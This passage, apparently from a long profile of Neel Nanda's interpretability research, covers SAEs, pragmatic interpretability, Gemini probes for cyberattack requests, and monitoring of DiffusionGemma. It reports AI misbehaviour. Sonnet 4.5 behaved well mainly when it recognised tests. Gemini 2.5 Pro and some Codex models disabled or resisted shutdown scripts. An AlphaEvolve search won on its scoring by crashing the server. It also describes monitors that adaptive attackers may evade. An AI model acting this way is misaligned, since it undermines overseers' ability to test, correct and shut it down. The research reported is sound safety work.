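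Someone, probably Nanda because the reply refers to "my team", told Marks that this experiment was only one reason for the change of mind. The others were that several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, their flaws were piling up, and the few successes looked contrived. Together these reasons make a stronger argument than any single experiment, and later evidence supports it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a 2026 conference, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

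Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them, and said the team would pause fundamental SAE research. They still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling model behaviour and finding flaws in datasets, and saw promise in using them to audit models and suggest hypotheses about large collections of text. They remained open to better designs and praised Matryoshka SAEs, a recent variant that seemed to reduce some known flaws.

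The post also praised linear probes, which the team thought could already monitor for unsafe behaviour using little compute. Nanda's own doubts began before the post. According to his MATS profile, he has been more pessimistic since mid-2024, around the time Gemma Scope came out, about ambitious interpretability, which aims at a near-complete account of how a network works.

### Mentoring and authorship

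Nanda was also supervising a second, larger group of researchers through MATS. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he takes on about eight people roughly every six months and looks for those who can already work fairly well on their own. He assigns one project to each pair of researchers and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so four pairs fit into one long evening. But he had about 16 people at the time because, he said, he is "not very good at getting the people to move on".

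Nanda bases his supervision on the idea that some research skills take much longer to learn and use than others. Most of the work is writing code, and a newcomer finds out within minutes or hours whether the code runs. Finding out whether a project was a good idea can take months, so people learn to judge this slowly, but an experienced supervisor can offer that judgement in a short meeting. Nanda therefore spends his time advising on which problem to choose, which experiment to run next and when to give up. He often doesn't read his mentees' code, and says he just hopes "it's not full of bugs". That is a weakness in a field where, by his own account, researchers easily fool themselves.

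Nanda had mentored about 50 people by 2025. Seven of them were working at leading AI companies and several had important government or regulatory jobs, according to 80,000 Hours. Conmy came through MATS and now runs the team's applied work. Nanda also recruited Joshua Engels, the second author of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and persuaded him to leave his doctorate a few years early. Nanda thinks this was the right decision but admits he is "very biased".

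In machine learning, the last name on a paper usually belongs to a senior adviser. Nanda is last on *Gemma Scope*, both papers about SAE design, Kantamneni and colleagues' paper and the negative-results post. *Gemma Scope* cites four more pieces on SAEs and related methods with Nanda last, led by Bart Bussmann, Jacob Dunefsky and Connor Kissane, none of whom were on the Gemma Scope team.

On the mentees' projects, senior authorship mostly means that he helped choose the question and judge the evidence, while other people ran the experiments. For the grokking paper, he worked out the algorithm himself. MATS lists his h-index, which counts both kinds of paper equally, as 34, meaning that 34 of his papers have at least 34 citations each.

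## The team's change of direction and Nanda's present role, 2025 to December 2026

In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his view of the field had moved from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He had at first thought there was a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, but now thought there was a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". He did not want people to give up on it, and he still believed it had been right to find out how far the ambitious version could go.

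### Why full understanding looks out of reach

Nanda gives the example of a model that answers "basketball" when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. Part of the network probably looks up the fact. Other parts may make "basketball" slightly more likely because the word "Jordan" appeared, or because basketball is a common answer to questions about sport, and others may favour an English word over a Chinese one. A full account of even this answer would have to include all these small influences. Nanda compares such an account to knowing a person well enough to say they were talking 1 per cent faster because they had slept half an hour less.

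He also expects to get only a noisy, partial list of the concepts a model uses. Even a complete list wouldn't show whether deception is a single concept or the result of many simple rules acting together. So a researcher can't rule out deception by inspecting the parts they understand, because it could be in the rest. Nanda made this point in a 2025 article, "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI", which he published in a personal capacity. He doesn't think any other method can offer a guarantee either, and he wants companies to combine several imperfect checks. This is a good argument against certainty, but it leaves open how reliable a partial check can be.

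Researchers can also misread the parts they think they understand. David Bau's group found a way to edit a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned out the old fact. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". A company that used such a method to delete dangerous knowledge might leave it in place.

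### Proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced that the team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now aimed to work directly on problems that matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It first chooses a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star. Since nobody can yet test methods on AGI, it then measures progress towards that goal with a proxy task, an objective task on today's models.

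The main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team dealt with this by steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. As Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change, the method was to record the activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and take the difference:

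v = a(test) − a(real user)

While the model runs, the researchers replace its activations h with h − cv, where c sets the strength. With this change, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in about 8 per cent of the tests.

Nanda concluded that a very crude method had made the tests of a leading model informative again, while years of ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed almost nothing. SAEs, which his team had spent most of 2024 on, did no better than the simple subtraction. The 8 per cent figure needs some care because the direction v might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. The December 2025 post raises this possibility, though the team doesn't think it happened here.

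A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that only notices a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lied without writing this down. The team therefore asks whether success on the task would change its view of progress on the larger goal. Its earlier measure of SAEs, how accurately they approximated a model's activations, was poor by that standard because nobody knew what an improvement in it meant for safety.

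Under this approach, a researcher can start somewhere promising and explore freely for about two weeks, but should then find a task that shows whether the discovery is real and useful. Nanda said in the talk that the team had been reading transcripts from Gemini 3's training and finding "a lot of weird stuff". The team still recommends SAEs for this sort of search, and Gemma Scope 2 provides them for Gemma 3.

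The post also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and saw that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, and they never needed to look at its activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

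### Probes in Gemini

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a commercial model judge a safety method on four things:

- **Effect.** It has to solve a problem that they care about.
- **Side effects.** A monitor for cybercrime, for example, must almost never react to ordinary users. Academic papers often don't check this.
- **Running cost.** Having a second large model read every request is expensive.
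- **Cost of building it in.** Permanently turning up a "be ethical" direction in Gemini would take very little arithmetic, but engineers would have to alter highly optimised code that many other teams rely on.

Linear probes, which had beaten SAEs in the team's own comparison, take little compute to run because they use activations that the model computes anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they made probes good enough on the other tests. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because many harmless ones look similar, such as a student asking how a famous break-in worked or a programmer asking for a security review of some code.

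The main problem was prompt length. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, but people also give Gemini whole codebases, up to about a million tokens long. An ordinary linear probe gives every token a score and takes the average. If ten tokens of an attack score 5 each and the other 999,990 score −1, the average is −0.99994, and the probe does not flag the attack. On very long prompts, this kind of probe missed 99 per cent of the attacks.

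Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the attack, but a million tokens also offer a million chances of a false alarm. One probe based on this idea caught every long attack and flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts. The design that the team selected is a compromise. It looks at every run of ten tokens, takes a weighted average of their scores, and keeps the highest result:

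score = max over t of (α₍t−9₎v₍t−9₎ + … + αₜvₜ) / (α₍t−9₎ + … + αₜ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is the weight given to that token, which the probe also learns to calculate. In the example above, the best run scores 5, however long the rest of the prompt is.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
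| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe, best run of ten | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training directly on long prompts worked slightly better than the selected design but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe missed over two-fifths of the disguised attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. The overall error of 2.64 per cent is a weighted figure, not the share of attacks missed. It looks small partly because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which makes sense for a product in which attacks are very rare.

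Kramár and colleagues write in places that their probes outperform language models. In their main results, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had lower overall error than the selected probe, though the margins of error are wide. The claim about cost is much stronger, since a probe is over 10,000 times cheaper to run. In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, fewer than one in ten, to Flash. One version made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

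The team also used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The search covered about 2,500 probe designs and independently produced the idea of taking the highest score. In another task, writing prompts to get past a model's defences, the system sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring counted the missing answer as a success.

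Google has put probes to detect cyberattacks into the public versions of Gemini, and the findings of Kramár and colleagues helped shape them. They don't report how well the probes work there, and they say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Nanda had raised the same doubt in 2025, when hardly anyone had had a chance to try breaking such a monitor.

Arthur Conmy proposed the project and wrote the final paper, János Kramár built much of the underlying code, and Nanda and Rohin Shah advised. The project is also not quite pragmatic interpretability as the December 2025 post defines it. In that post, blocking today's misuse counts as applied work, because the task is the goal and not a stand-in for a later one. But Nanda had argued for doing such work anyway, because once a company has probes running for a problem it cares about now, adding one for deception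 is a small change to an existing system.

### A model that writes by diffusion

The shutdown investigation worked because Gemini's chain of thought was readable, but future models may do more of their reasoning in vectors, lists of numbers that people can't read directly. In December 2025 the team called detecting deception in such models extremely important but hard to study productively, because nobody knew what the models would look like. Six months later the team had a real example of such a model from its own company.

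Most language models write one token at a time, and a person can read each token before the model computes the next. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma instead works on its output over many steps and carries vectors from one step to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured its opaque serial depth, which is how much computation happens in sequence between states that people can interpret. This depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can interpret the intermediate steps, but only 1.1 times if those steps count as interpretable.

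Engels and colleagues also distinguish reading the steps from knowing how the model got from one to the next, since a person could understand every snapshot and still be unable to reconstruct the reasoning. The team found that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. That is reassuring for this model but is weak evidence about later models that might rely more on vectors. Joshua Engels, Callum McDougall and Bilal Chughtai did most of the work, and Nanda was again an adviser.

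### The case for ambition

Some of the first objections to the December 2025 post were about science in general. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world, and to consider only plans that would pay off within ten years. The team had acknowledged in the post that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and that its members disagreed about how much of it there should be. It thinks the field already has plenty of this research, because many researchers enjoy it most, but admits that it can't easily tell how many people are attempting full reverse-engineering. Lindsey, whose steering experiment is the post's main example, prefers to follow curiosity and use objective tasks mostly as a check at the end.

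*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post replying to the team, argues more specifically that interpretability methods take extra effort and, under the new approach, must compete on the same tasks with methods that ignore a model's internals. The work that survives is then whatever scores well, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The Gemini probes fit this description because they can detect that a request is probably an attack without explaining how Gemini represents one or what it does with the information.

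The team had already argued in its post that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams who didn't know the goal to find it. Most teams found it, and the winning team used an SAE. This is a better test of understanding than detecting cyberattacks, but not a perfect one. The teams could search a set of the model's training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so a team could succeed by finding those instead of understanding the model.

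In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata disputes the pessimism itself. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, worked with Chris Olah on the early research that led the field to believe in superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into shared neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread the evidence.

Part of the new evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model in which the early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for particular kinds of car, rather than neurons that packed unrelated things together.

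Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model were interpretable. Many neurons that seem to do unrelated things may have grown step by step. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

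In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Another model used these to distinguish texts that would activate a neuron from random text, a fairly easy test, and was right 95 per cent of the time. When it used the descriptions to imitate strong activations token by token, it repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

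*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides some support from outside Goodfire. It looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated questions about password-cracking software and the Gospels, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

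If these findings hold up, they undermine one of Nanda's reasons for pessimism, that researchers will never have a good list of a model's concepts. They would also help explain why SAEs disappointed his team, since SAEs were built to separate concepts that might not be mixed together in the first place. But they don't answer the argument about Michael Jordan, because a model with readable neurons can still combine thousands of them in a single answer. The December 2025 post describes networks as having some clear structure plus a long tail of messy rules. Most of Goodfire's evidence is about strong activations, so anyone who wants to rule out deception would still have to account for the weak ones.

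### Anthropic changes course

Anthropic, which had been the main centre of the ambitious programme, moved in the same direction a year after Nanda's team. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning, and to find out what causes unwanted behaviour.

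The reasons are partly different from Nanda's. Claude models and other AI systems had been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and investigators needed to know why the models had acted as they did. Anthropic had also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This complicates the advice to try simple methods first, because reading the chain of thought is one of the simplest methods and the DeepMind team had found it remarkably effective. If reading the chain of thought stops working, researchers will have to rely more on activations.

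Lindsey's team still does basic science, studying how models think and how they generalise from their training. It now also looks for descriptions at levels other than individual components and their connections.

### The post in December 2026

Nanda still leads the team, though "mechanistic interpretability" no longer describes all of its work. The team uses steering and probes, which rely on a model's internals but don't necessarily explain them. It also reads models' chains of thought, which can explain behaviour without any examination of the internals. According to the December 2025 post, the team doesn't much care what it is called. Conmy leads its applied side, which develops methods for Google's products.

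Nanda's case for doing this inside a company is based on how large organisations work. He used to assume that a company would already be introducing any safety measure that made money and would block any that didn't. He now thinks this was badly wrong, because most people are busy, few have the job of looking for missed opportunities, and many safety measures would meet no opposition if someone else did the work. 80,000 Hours raised with him the view of Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, that many researchers have more freedom outside the leading companies. The drawback is that outsiders may develop methods that a company can't easily use.

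He has also become less worried about safety research that makes AI more useful. In 2023 this was his best guess about how his own work might do harm. By 2025 he was saying that safety work which doesn't improve a model's capabilities at all is probably bad safety work, because a safe model is one that does what people want. He judges work by whether it helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general. He concedes that companies would fix many problems without a safety team, but late and in a hurry, usually by adding training examples. He doesn't think that would work for deception.

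Nanda refuses to say in public how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or when he expects AGI. He thinks that people give too much weight to numbers from prominent researchers, and that being good at interpretability doesn't make him good at forecasting. He also doubts that the numbers would make much difference. AGI might arrive very soon, in 10 to 20 years or much later, and he wants the safety community to prepare for all three and put much of its effort into the earliest. The case for pragmatic interpretability does rely on short timelines, but they only have to be plausible.
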